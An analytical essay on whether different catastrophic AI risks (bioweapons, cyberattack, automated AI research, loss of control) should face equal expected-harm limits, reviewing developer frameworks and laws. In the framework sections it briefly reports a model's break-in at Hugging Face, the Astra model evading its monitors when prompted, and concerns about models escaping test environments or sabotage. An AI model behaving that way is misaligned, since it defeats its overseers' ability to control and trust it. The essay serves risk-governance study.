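# When should some catastrophic AI risks face stricter limits than others?

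## What does it mean to hold different AI risks to equal limits?

Developers and a growing number of governments regard a few of the dangers from frontier AI systems, the most advanced general-purpose models, as potentially catastrophic. They set a separate limit for each danger, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattack. These limits can differ in strictness, and some differences may rest on good reasons and others on habit or politics. Telling them apart requires a default for comparison. The natural default is to allow the same expected harm from every risk, where expected harm is the probability of each harmful outcome times its size, summed over outcomes.

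### The main risk domains

A risk domain is a group of harms that come about in a similar way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys the safety policies of an industry group that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and reports an emerging consensus on three domains. The first is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, where AI could give people with few resources an ability that only a few well-resourced organizations have had. The second is cyberattacks on critical systems. The third, which the Forum calls "advanced autonomous behavior", covers both the automation of AI research and loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' or society's wishes in ways people cannot stop or correct.

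Loss of control and automated AI research are better treated separately. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that automated AI research has no single harm pathway. It could worsen other risks, including loss of control. The International AI Safety Report uses a different grouping, with cyber and biological attacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

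Developers put only some AI risks on the list. The Forum names four features that qualify a risk: AI adds to the danger beyond what existing tools allow, the harm could be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and it could arrive very fast or prove irreversible. If irreversibility and scale help qualify a risk for the list, they can justify a stricter limit on one listed risk than on another only if the two differ in how irreversible or how large the harm is.

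### From capability to risk

Most existing limits are capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards or a halt. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a developer or a society will accept. A well-known example is the US aviation rule that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this limit to once in 114,155 aircraft-years.

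AI has nothing comparable in general use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) says capability thresholds are popular partly because testers can measure ability more easily than anyone can estimate risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the policies of twelve companies, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

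*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capabilities, which are sources of risk, from the risks themselves. The damage a model can do by finding software flaws depends on who can use the model, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. International safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), and a capability threshold alone specifies neither. Capability thresholds such as "helps a novice make a known pathogen" and "breaks into a corporate network unaided" therefore share no scale, and nobody can tell just by reading them whether they are equally strict.

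A risk model supplies the scale. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) build one in six steps. They choose representative scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. They break each scenario into parts that an expert can estimate: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage follows. They then estimate these quantities for a world without AI, using historical data where it exists. Next they pick indicators of AI ability, usually benchmark scores, and ask experts how likely a step of the attack would be to succeed if a given task were the hardest a model could reliably do. Finally, they combine the answers by repeated random sampling, which gives a range of outcomes. Anyone with such a model can start from a risk threshold and work backward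 to the test score at which a developer would reach it.

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. The probabilities of success at each stage multiply, so if one necessary stage succeeds only one time in a thousand, perfect AI help with all the others cannot raise the attack's overall chance of success above one in a thousand. A model can therefore score very well on a test of biological knowledge but add little risk, as long as the physical stages remain hard. However, an attacker who can choose among several routes through a stage is more likely to get past it than any single route would suggest.

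### The formula for expected harm

For misuse, where a person uses AI to cause harm, the calculation for each route to harm is

expected harm per year = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm per success. Adding up the routes gives the total for the domain. AI's contribution is the difference between the result with AI and the result without it:

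AI's contribution = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

Suppose that without AI there would be 200 attempts a year at some kind of attack, that 1% would succeed, and that each success would kill five people. Expected harm is 10 deaths a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 300 and the success rate to 2%, expected harm rises to 30 deaths a year, 20 of them due to AI, though neither change looks dramatic alone. AI can also increase the harm from each success, for example by helping attackers go after larger, richer and better-defended victims. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett et al., 2025) calls this "target uplift" and separates it from AI's effects on success rates and the number of attacks.

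Anterola and colleagues have tried this for cyberattacks. They put worldwide cyber harm without AI at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organizations in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion. They offer the second figure as an illustration. Most of the inputs are their own provisional estimates, and they don't count defenders' use of AI, although nearly three-quarters of the total comes from phishing and other commodity crime, where they judge defensive AI to be most mature. They give no figure for biological weapons because the evidence is too thin.

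Isolating AI's contribution to a risk by subtracting a baseline is difficult. Jackson and colleagues warn that no-AI baselines are becoming harder to establish as attackers use AI in ways nobody records. The Frontier Model Forum describes a disagreement over which baseline to use. A fixed historical baseline keeps the standard steady but could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline counts only the risk a new model adds beyond AI that is already available, which allows "risk creep", where each release adds a little risk and the total keeps growing. Murray and colleagues note that loss of control has no baseline in the ordinary sense, since without AI there is nothing to lose control of. All of its expected harm therefore counts as AI's contribution, whereas for cyberattacks only the increase over the baseline does.

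### The equal-harm rule and the case for it

The equal-harm rule allows the same expected harm in every risk domain. A limit is more stringent the less expected harm it allows, so the rule makes all the limits equally stringent. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the main argument for this rule in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*. When different risks are measured in the same unit, a decision-maker can apply the same limit to each and use safety resources consistently across them.

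The case for equal limits is partly moral and partly economic. A death from a pathogen and a death from a sabotaged hospital network are equally bad, so a looser limit in one domain treats the people who would die there as mattering less. Unequal limits can also hide wasted money. Suppose a developer tolerates 100 expected deaths a year from biological misuse and one from cyberattack, and a million dollars would cut either risk by a tenth. Spending the money on biology would prevent 10 expected deaths, while spending it on cyber would prevent only 0.1. The economic argument is the weaker of the two because it assumes that the risks cost about the same to reduce. If one costs far more to reduce than another, equal limits don't make the best use of money.

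Later work has been readier to measure different risks in the same units than to hold them to the same limit. Anterola and colleagues use expected harm for cyber and biological misuse, but for automated AI research they instead propose a threshold based on whether a model breaks the existing trend in the rate of AI progress. Murray and colleagues value quantification partly because it lets people compare AI risks with each other and with better-studied risks in other industries. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, would sort AI systems into tiers by expected harm and attach safeguards to each tier, but they doubt that the method works for every risk. They say the outcomes of losing control vary so widely that its severity is hard to estimate, and damage to fundamental rights may be impossible to quantify. Stelling and colleagues want companies to state a maximum risk for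 each domain, and add that the maximums need not differ.

Two proposals conflict with the rule more directly. Campos and colleagues treat the total tolerable risk as a budget that a developer may divide unequally among capabilities, according to their expected benefits and the developer's priorities. A company building a coding assistant could use most of its budget on cyber risk. Total harm would still be limited, but the limits would no longer be equal across domains. Touzet and colleagues, whose work Jackson and colleagues summarize, would reserve absolute guarantees for events that society finds categorically unacceptable and use probabilities for the rest. An absolute guarantee allows no expected harm, so those events would face a stricter limit than any others.

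The budget idea also exposes a weakness in the equal-harm rule, because the total harm allowed depends on how people draw the boundaries. CBRN is usually one domain, but it contains four kinds of weapon. If each domain may carry 10 expected deaths a year, splitting CBRN into four raises its allowance from 10 to 40, even though the risk itself hasn't changed. The total also depends on the number of developers. Caputo and colleagues observe that society accepts risk from all AI companies together, and ten companies that each stay within a limit of 10 can produce 100 expected deaths a year. Equal limits are well defined only once someone has specified the list of domains, the period, and whether the limit applies to a model, a company or the whole industry.

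### Equal harm means very unequal probabilities

Suppose each domain has a limit of 10 expected deaths a year and, for simplicity, contains only one possible event. The highest acceptable annual probability of that event is then 10 divided by the number of people it would kill.

| Deaths if the event happens | Highest acceptable probability per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
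| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 8 billion (roughly everyone alive) | 1 in 800 million | 10 |

The limits in all three rows are equally strict in the relevant sense, although the acceptable probability in the last is eight million times smaller than in the first. Human extinction is so much worse than a cyberattack that it deserves a far lower probability limit, and the equal-harm rule already accounts fully for that difference. Citing the size of the disaster again to justify a still lower limit is double counting, because the harm estimate already includes it. A justification for unequal strictness must identify a feature of the risk that probability times deaths leaves out.

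Calculating expected deaths can also show that a limit that seems stricter is actually more lenient. A developer might accept a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a cyberattack that kills 1,000 people, but only a 1 in a million yearly chance of a loss of control that kills all 8 billion people. The loss-of-control limit allows 8,000 expected deaths a year, 800 times as many as the 10 allowed by the cyberattack limit, even though the probability it permits is 10,000 times lower.

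Nobody can currently verify a probability of 1 in 800 million for loss of control. Aviation can use probabilities that small because it has long records and well-understood ways of failing, and frontier AI has neither. For the largest disasters, the rule is more useful as a check on whether limits are consistent than as a test a developer could pass. The rule also works only if losses are finite, since no probability above zero would be low enough for an unlimited loss.

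### Where a limit can be stricter

One limit can be stricter than another by taking effect earlier or by requiring more of the developer once it does. Company policies usually separate the two. Once a model crosses what the Frontier Model Forum calls an "enabling capability threshold", the developer must show that the model with its safeguards meets a further standard before training or deployment continues. Campos and colleagues add that fixing any two of the trigger, the required safeguards and the tolerated risk determines the third.

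Under a limit of 10 expected deaths a year, a model that would cause 20 without safeguards needs safeguards that remove half of the harm, and one that would cause 1,000 needs safeguards that remove 99%. A model that would cause fewer than 10 needs no extra safeguards, so the trigger for requiring them belongs at 10. If a developer instead sets the trigger in one domain at the ability level that corresponds to 1,000 expected deaths, models just below it are released with almost 1,000 expected deaths a year and no extra protection. This late trigger makes the limit as a whole lax, even if strong safeguards make models just above it very safe.

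An early trigger can mislead in the opposite way, by making a limit look stricter than it is. Campos and colleagues note that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so capability is the main thing they can adjust. Stelling and colleagues found that safeguards against loss of control were especially underdeveloped, and that most companies described open research directions instead of a plan. A developer who halts earlier for loss of control than for cyberattack may be applying the same limit to both and compensating for weaker safeguards against loss of control. To tell whether two limits are equally strict, one has to compare the expected harm that remains, both below the trigger and after safeguards are in place.

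### Deaths, dollars and freedom

Holding different risks to equal limits assumes a common unit of harm. Analysts tend to count cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in deaths, and converting between them requires a price per death. Definitions of catastrophe that list a number of deaths beside a sum of money suggest such a price, if we treat the two as equally bad, but these prices vary widely. California's frontier AI law pairs more than 50 deaths with $1 billion in damage, or about $20 million per death. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey covering 24 AI risk domains, worked with an example of more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, or $100,000 per death. A cyber limit of $200 million a year would equal 10 deaths at California's price and 2,000 at the survey's.

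Lost freedom is even harder to convert to a common measure. People could permanently lose control of AI systems without anyone dying, and a limit measured in deaths would count that loss as zero. Anyone who applies the equal-harm rule to loss of control therefore has to decide how many deaths a given loss of freedom equals. Otherwise, they can do what Caputo and colleagues recommend when harms can't be quantified, which is to describe representative scenarios and rank how bad each would be.

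## Where are AI risks already held to unequal limits?

The largest AI developers set capability thresholds that differ between risk domains, both in what triggers action and in what the developer must then do. A company can therefore end up stricter about one risk than another without having decided to be.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. OpenAI was rewriting its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) by August 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but still applied the framework's thresholds when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's two levels are "High", for abilities that significantly increase an existing danger, and "Critical", for abilities that carry a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

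| Risk domain | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significant help for people with basic training to make and use known weapons: keep current filters, access controls and security. Ability to stand in for the few experts who could develop new weapons: extend those protections to more uses. | High, meaningful help for novices to make known weapons: security and safeguards against misuse. Critical, help for experts to create highly dangerous new threats, or making a weapon without human help: halt development. |
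| Cyberattack | No threshold. | High, automating attacks on reasonably defended targets, or finding and exploiting useful flaws: security, safeguards against misuse, and safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use. Critical, doing this against many hardened systems without human help: halt development. |
| Automated AI research | Replacing all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress: ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and outside review. | High, the equivalent of a skilled engineering assistant for every researcher: security only. Critical, full automation of AI research: halt development. |
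| Loss of control | A plausible ability to carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe: publish an assessment of abilities, tendencies, monitoring and risk. | No threshold of its own. OpenAI studies autonomy, self-replication and the undermining of safeguards as research topics. |

Anthropic's policy sets a lower threshold for loss of control than for known biological and chemical weapons, but commits the company to less once that threshold is met. The loss-of-control threshold applies once sabotage is plausible, and Anthropic then commits to describing the risk in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The weapons threshold applies only if the model gives significant help, and Anthropic then commits to protections at least as strong as its present ones.

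Anthropic also recommends standards for the whole industry, and these differ in another way. For known biological weapons, a developer should make a strong argument that small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. For loss of control, it should argue that AI systems will not carry out the sabotage. Read literally, only the biological standard allows a small increase in risk. The policy doesn't explain this difference, which may just be a result of drafting. Anthropic accepts that the argument about sabotage may at first be simple and rest mainly on what models cannot do.

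Anthropic recommends stronger security against model theft for new biological weapons than for known ones, roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organization RAND. The recommendation concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, and attackers with millions of dollars. Greater damage and more capable attackers both raise expected harm, so the equal-harm rule would also require stronger safeguards here.

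Anthropic doesn't promise to meet these recommendations on its own. Before February 2026, its policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever competitors did. It now argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) judged that admitting this constraint was better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

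OpenAI's responses are the same in every domain at the Critical level but differ at the High level. There, only cyber ability triggers a requirement for safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use. OpenAI's reason is that a model with this ability that could also act on its own for long periods might break out of its test environment or bypass monitoring, which would compromise the company's ability to control every other risk. OpenAI requires the least at the High level for automated AI research, because it treats that threshold as a milestone by which it should have made progress on safety and security for the Critical level.

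### Automated AI research and the pace of progress

Both companies judge automated AI research partly by how fast AI improves. Anthropic looks for a doubling in the rate of progress, with automation as a plausible cause. The measure is AI progress per year, not output per researcher. If computing power and algorithms together normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold (9 × 9) improvement in a year. OpenAI's Critical threshold applies when a new generation of models takes one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that speed lasts for several months. A research agent better than any human scientist would also meet OpenAI's threshold.

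These thresholds are hard to compare because one uses a trend as its baseline and the other a fixed year, and neither measures harm. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold would not apply if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would have been without them, as long as the overall rate stayed constant or fell. The company wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, in which better AI builds better AI at an increasing rate. A steady but very fast rate could still leave society too little time to respond to new dangers.

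Anthropic has the threshold because faster AI research could bring on all the other threats very quickly. OpenAI is concerned that oversight would not keep up. Both are sound reasons to limit automated AI research, but neither establishes how strict the limit should be relative to the one on biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues find that a shared minimum based on the rate of progress would already cover the language that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use. The companies therefore agree more closely on this risk than on cyberattack, even though they have no harm estimate for automated AI research.

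### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework comes closest to a limit on expected harm. Its cyber threshold applies when a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, without that comparison. Anterola and colleagues point out that one model could reach OpenAI's High level and stay below Google DeepMind's threshold. They still judge that the two companies have roughly the same harm in mind, and that a common standard is therefore feasible. OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

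Meta's February 2025 framework set the same limits for cyberattacks as for chemical and biological weapons. Meta would not release a model at its "high" risk level and would stop developing one at its "critical" level, unless it could reduce the risk. The framework set no separate limit for loss of control.

Elon Musk's company xAI is unusual in setting numerical limits. Its August 2025 framework required that models answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. For loss of control, the limit was fewer than 1 in 2 dishonest answers on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its answers to neutral questions when a prompt gives it a reason to lie.

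The two limits measure different things, so the tenfold gap between them doesn't show that the biology limit is stricter. The biology limit applies to the share of dangerous requests that get past a safeguard. The other applies to the share of test questions on which a model lies, which is a rough sign of whether people could trust it with more power. To calculate expected harm from either number, we would have to estimate how often such failures occur in real use and how much damage each one causes. A lie on a test question may do no harm, and an honest model could still cause a disaster by mistake.

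Even the biology limit is hard to interpret by itself, because people can ask again. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, someone who rephrased a request 14 times would have a 51% chance of getting at least one:

1 − (19/20)¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

Real attempts aren't independent, and a company may ban a user who keeps trying. But a limit on answers per query is little help in predicting how many determined people will eventually succeed.

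### Formal limits and actual practice

Two cases in 2026 showed that a company's conduct can be more or less strict than its written policy. OpenAI first treated a model as having High cyber ability in February. In March it applied the matching safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Its next major model, GPT-5.5, triggered the same safeguards in April, and OpenAI released it broadly with them in place.

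That same month, Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview because it was worried about the model's hacking ability. Those organizations used the model to find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic restricted the model even though its policy had no formal threshold for cyber risk. In practice, it limited access to its model more tightly than OpenAI did, although OpenAI's written policy was stricter about cyber risk.

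Restricting access reduces expected harm even if the model's abilities stay the same. Anterola and colleagues represent this with an exposure factor:

expected harm under a given form of release = exposure factor × expected harm with public access

The factor equals 1 for public access through a company's own servers and is lower for restricted access. It can exceed 1 if a company publishes the model itself, since anyone can then copy it and remove its safeguards. A capability threshold alone cannot capture these differences. For example, if restricting access cut exposure to one-tenth (an illustrative figure), the $67.9 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues estimate for public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would fall to about $6.8 billion.

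OpenAI's Astra model shows a gap in the other direction. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. Its framework calls for halting development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not yet confirmed that Astra was at that level, and it stopped only the work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements.

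Around the same time, OpenAI was dealing with a break-in that another of its unreleased models had carried out at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It estimated that monitoring, one of the new safeguards, used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered.

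On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had Critical cyber ability and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. In tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra had refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first. It released Astra broadly two days later, and disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to.

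OpenAI can argue that it followed its framework, since it described the safeguards it thought a Critical model needed before releasing one. But the framework has no Critical standard that outsiders could check those safeguards against. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its training practices. In cyber, a "halt" turned out to mean several weeks of partial pauses. OpenAI uses the same word for biological weapons and automated AI research, but nobody yet knows whether it would mean the same there.

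### One severity line in law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same severity threshold across risk domains. Both cover risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the casualty threshold at 100 people, and later amendments changed it to match California's law.

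OpenAI also uses one threshold for all its domains, but sets it much higher, at death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If that means at least 2,000 people and $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is 40 times California's in casualties and 200 times in dollars. Anthropic reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and handles the California definition in separate documents.

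Risks that share a severity line can still face unequal limits, because the line doesn't account for probability. A 1% yearly chance of killing 60 people means 0.6 expected deaths a year, while a 1% yearly chance of killing a million means 10,000. Both outcomes are above the severity line in California's SB 53. The law applies to "foreseeable and material" risks but sets no probability at which a risk becomes material. It requires large developers to publish their own thresholds and lets them decide how strict each should be.

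The California law's definition of catastrophic risk also treats domains differently. It covers biological weapons if a model gives a person expert-level help, but it covers cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a terrorist used a model's expert-level advice to release a pathogen and 60 people died, the deaths would fall within the definition. The same number of deaths might fall outside it if a hacker caused them by using a closely supervised model to shut down a hospital network.

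SB 53 sets a lower reporting threshold for loss of control than for biological weapons. Developers must report any incident in which loss of control causes death or bodily injury, whereas harm from a biological weapon must generally be catastrophic before they have to report it. This difference is easier to defend than the one in the definition, because a report burdens developers much less than a halt, and a small loss of control may be an early sign of a larger one.

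The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers four named risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each risk, a developer must define measurable tiers based at least partly on model capabilities, including one tier that its model hasn't reached. The developer must also explain how the tiers determine whether the risk is acceptable, and include a safety margin. The code doesn't set how much risk is acceptable or require the limit to be the same in every domain.

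Laws can also change which risks a company covers. OpenAI's 2025 framework leaves out persuasion because the company concluded that it didn't fit the criteria for severe harm. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to comply with the California law and the EU code, includes both harmful manipulation and loss of control.

### Deliberate and accidental differences

Companies explain some of the differences by how harm would occur. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because biological weapons could do more damage. In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its security standard for models with dangerous biological knowledge to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger came from many users getting around the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. These deliberate choices can fit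 the equal-harm rule because they direct effort to where it prevents more harm.

Other differences reflect what companies can measure. OpenAI sets a threshold for a risk only if it can test for that risk and the risk meets other criteria. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research list in 2025, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Long-range autonomy and self-replication are on the same list because OpenAI thinks it hasn't yet worked out well enough how they would cause harm. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but the company tests only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess. These gaps are not evidence that looser limits are justified, because a risk that is hard to measure can still be large.

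Anthropic appears to lack a cyber threshold because it never finished setting one. Its May 2025 policy described cyber abilities that could pose serious risks, but left the exact threshold and safeguards undecided. Anterola and colleagues note that the February 2026 version dropped the category without settling either. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview two months later, so it is unlikely to have considered cyberattacks unimportant.

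Competition can also make limits unequal. OpenAI may weaken its safeguards in one domain if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that domain without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the competitor. If a rival released a poorly protected model with strong cyber abilities, OpenAI could relax its cyber safeguards and keep its biological ones unchanged. The two limits would then differ because of what a competitor released, regardless of which harm is larger.

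If a company hasn't stated its risk tolerance, outsiders have trouble telling whether its limits differ deliberately or by accident. The evaluation group METR, whose review Anterola and colleagues summarize, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve company policies and conditions for halting development in eight. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored company policies between 8% and 35% overall on 65 criteria. Policies that scored low on risk tolerance usually did so because they gave no number. If a company published the highest probability it would accept for a given number of deaths in each domain, others could calculate which of its limits was stricter and ask why.

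## How can a principled reason be told from a rationalization?

A company can almost always find a reason why one of its limits is stricter than another, so finding one proves little. The reason is a rationalization if the company chose the limit on other grounds, such as cost or habit, and looked for the reason afterward.

### How people rationalize

Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, describe rationalization as a biased search. Someone favors a conclusion because of something that isn't evidence for it, such as self-interest, and then looks for a justification. The same interest lowers the standard the justification has to meet. In their example, a newspaper seller mistakenly gives a customer named Dana a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. Dana tells herself that a man who can't count shouldn't be selling newspapers, that some of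 his papers were wet last week, and that nearly everyone keeps such mistakes. She would have thought it plainly wrong for a stranger to keep the money in the same situation.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2018) write that rationalization needs a motive and an opportunity, and people setting safety limits can have both. A company has a motive to favor lenient limits because they let it release a profitable model sooner. A regulator who fears blame, or a campaigner who wants AI development to stop, has a motive to favor strict ones. The opportunity arises because comparing a pandemic with a loss of control takes so many judgments that a preference can sway several of them without anyone noticing.

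The people making the judgments may not notice either. Schwitzgebel and Ellis cite experiments in which the order and framing of moral dilemmas swayed professional philosophers as much as anyone else. Afterward, the philosophers were at least as likely as others to endorse general principles that made their judgments look reasonable. Most of this happens outside awareness, so asking a company's staff whether they are sincere won't settle much. Outsiders need tests that they can apply to the argument. A good reason for holding one risk domain to a stricter or looser limit than another should pass five:

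1. The harm estimate does not already include it.
2. It applies to every domain that shares the feature it names.
3. The people who offer it accept it even when it leads to the result that costs them more.
4. It implies roughly how large the difference between the limits should be.
5. They fix it before they know the model's results.

### Counting a fact once

Double counting means using a fact to tighten the limit when the harm estimate already includes it. This is most likely when one person makes the estimate and another sets the limit.

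Suppose the limit is 10 expected deaths a year, and a pandemic would kill 1 million people in its first year. Recovery would take decades, and a forecaster estimates that poverty and broken health systems would kill another 4 million people in that time, so she raises the harm estimate to 5 million deaths. A policy maker then divides the limit by ten because recovery would take decades.

| Where recovery counts | Deaths in the estimate | Limit (expected deaths per year) | Highest acceptable probability per year |
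|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1 million | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| In the estimate only | 5 million | 10 | 1 in 500,000 |
| In the limit only | 1 million | 2 | 1 in 500,000 |
| In both | 5 million | 1 | 1 in 5 million |

The forecaster's adjustment makes the acceptable probability five times smaller, which is correct if her numbers are correct. The policy maker's adjustment makes it another ten times smaller. The policy still allows a 1 in 500,000 probability of a cyberattack that kills 5 million people at once, so it now treats a death from the pandemic as ten times worse than a death from the cyberattack, even though nobody decided that it should.

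Either the forecaster or the policy maker could have made the adjustment alone. If the forecaster had counted only first-year deaths, the policy maker could have cut the limit from 10 to 2 and reached the same probability. The table also shows that dividing by ten was wrong even without the double counting, because the extra deaths justified dividing by only five.

The policy maker might have had a different reason, such as that a society still recovering from one disaster might be less able to survive a second. If the forecaster left out this cost, tightening the limit to account for it would not be double counting, but the size of the change should reflect only the omitted cost. To check whether it was omitted, the policy maker needs to know what the estimate includes, which a total number of deaths doesn't show.

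Safety margins can hide the same mistake. Koessler and colleagues, who made the main argument for equal limits, also think it prudent to use larger margins for more consequential and irreversible harms. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise margins that allow for uncertainty in both risk estimates and safeguards. A margin makes sense if the estimate may be too low. But if the forecaster has already chosen a figure from the high end of her range to be safe, adding a margin for the same uncertainty counts it twice.

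Double counting also makes it unclear who made which decision. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's *Fallacies of risk* (2004) lists ten common errors in public arguments about risk, including the "technocratic fallacy" that because scientists can say how dangerous something is, they should also decide whether it is acceptable. In passages that Judith Curry (2013) reprinted, Hansson cites Wendy Wagner's finding that policy choices at the US Environmental Protection Agency were often camouflaged as science. A forecaster who raises an estimate because she feels that pandemics deserve extra caution similarly hides a value judgment in a factual estimate. Her judgment may be right, but it belongs in the limit, where others can see it and disagree.

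### Treating like cases alike

A reason for a stricter limit on one risk may apply equally to others. In *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000), Hansson argues that multiplying probability by severity leaves out whether people consented to a risk and whether the same people bear the risk and get the benefits. These are real omissions, so a company that tightened its biological limit because the victims never consented would not be counting probability or severity twice. But the victims of a cyberattack or a loss of control over AI wouldn't have consented either, so lack of consent may justify strict limits on all three risks but not a stricter limit on biological risk alone.

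US safety standards for oil and gas facilities apply this kind of reason consistently. According to Koessler and colleagues, the standards set stricter risk limits for vulnerable groups in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. The inclusion of prisons suggests that vulnerability is the real reason. If the stricter limits covered only schools, they might reflect sympathy for children, with vulnerability as the excuse.

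A single decision rarely reveals this kind of inconsistency. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe an experiment by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner (2002) in which participants assessed college applicants who had either high test scores and mediocre school records or the reverse. Participants who had scored high on a measure of prejudice tended to rank test scores as more important when a Black applicant had the weaker test scores, and school achievement as more important when a Black applicant had the weaker school record. Either ranking is reasonable by itself, but the pattern across cases reveals the bias.

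American courts make a similar comparison when they review government agencies. In *Melody Music v. FCC* (1965), the Federal Communications Commission had refused to renew a radio station's license because its owners had been involved in rigged television quiz shows. Yet it had renewed NBC's licenses, even though NBC had broadcast such shows. The court sent the case back because the commission had not explained the difference, but it did not order the commission to treat the two alike. Equal limits can work the same way, as a default that a developer may depart from only by stating which relevant difference justifies it.

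Hansson would object to making equal limits the default. He calls it a myth that every sector should decide on safety measures by the same standards, because traffic safety is tied to town planning and workplace safety to labor law. However, the consistency test requires the same reasons to count everywhere, and the same reasons can lead to different limits. For example, if strong cyber ability also helps defenders, that benefit could justify a looser cyber limit, but the developer would then have to give the same weight to an equal benefit in biology.

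A company can get around this test by describing a feature so narrowly that only one domain has it. For example, "harm that spreads through living cells" singles out biological weapons, but the company would still need to explain why spreading through cells matters more than spreading through computer networks. If the reason is that spreading through cells kills more people, the harm estimate already accounts for that.

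### Accepting the costlier result

Some arguments can be made at any time, but people make them only when the conclusion suits them. Hansson's "delay fallacy" is the argument that no one should act yet because waiting will bring more knowledge. The premise is true at almost every stage of a decision, so people can nearly always use it to postpone safety measures, even while the problem gets worse.

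A company might postpone an expensive safeguard because research will soon show whether it is needed. The same argument supports postponing a release because research will soon show whether the model is safe. If the company accepts only the first conclusion, it is applying an unstated condition that waiting must cost it little. Cost can be a legitimate consideration, but the company should defend it openly.

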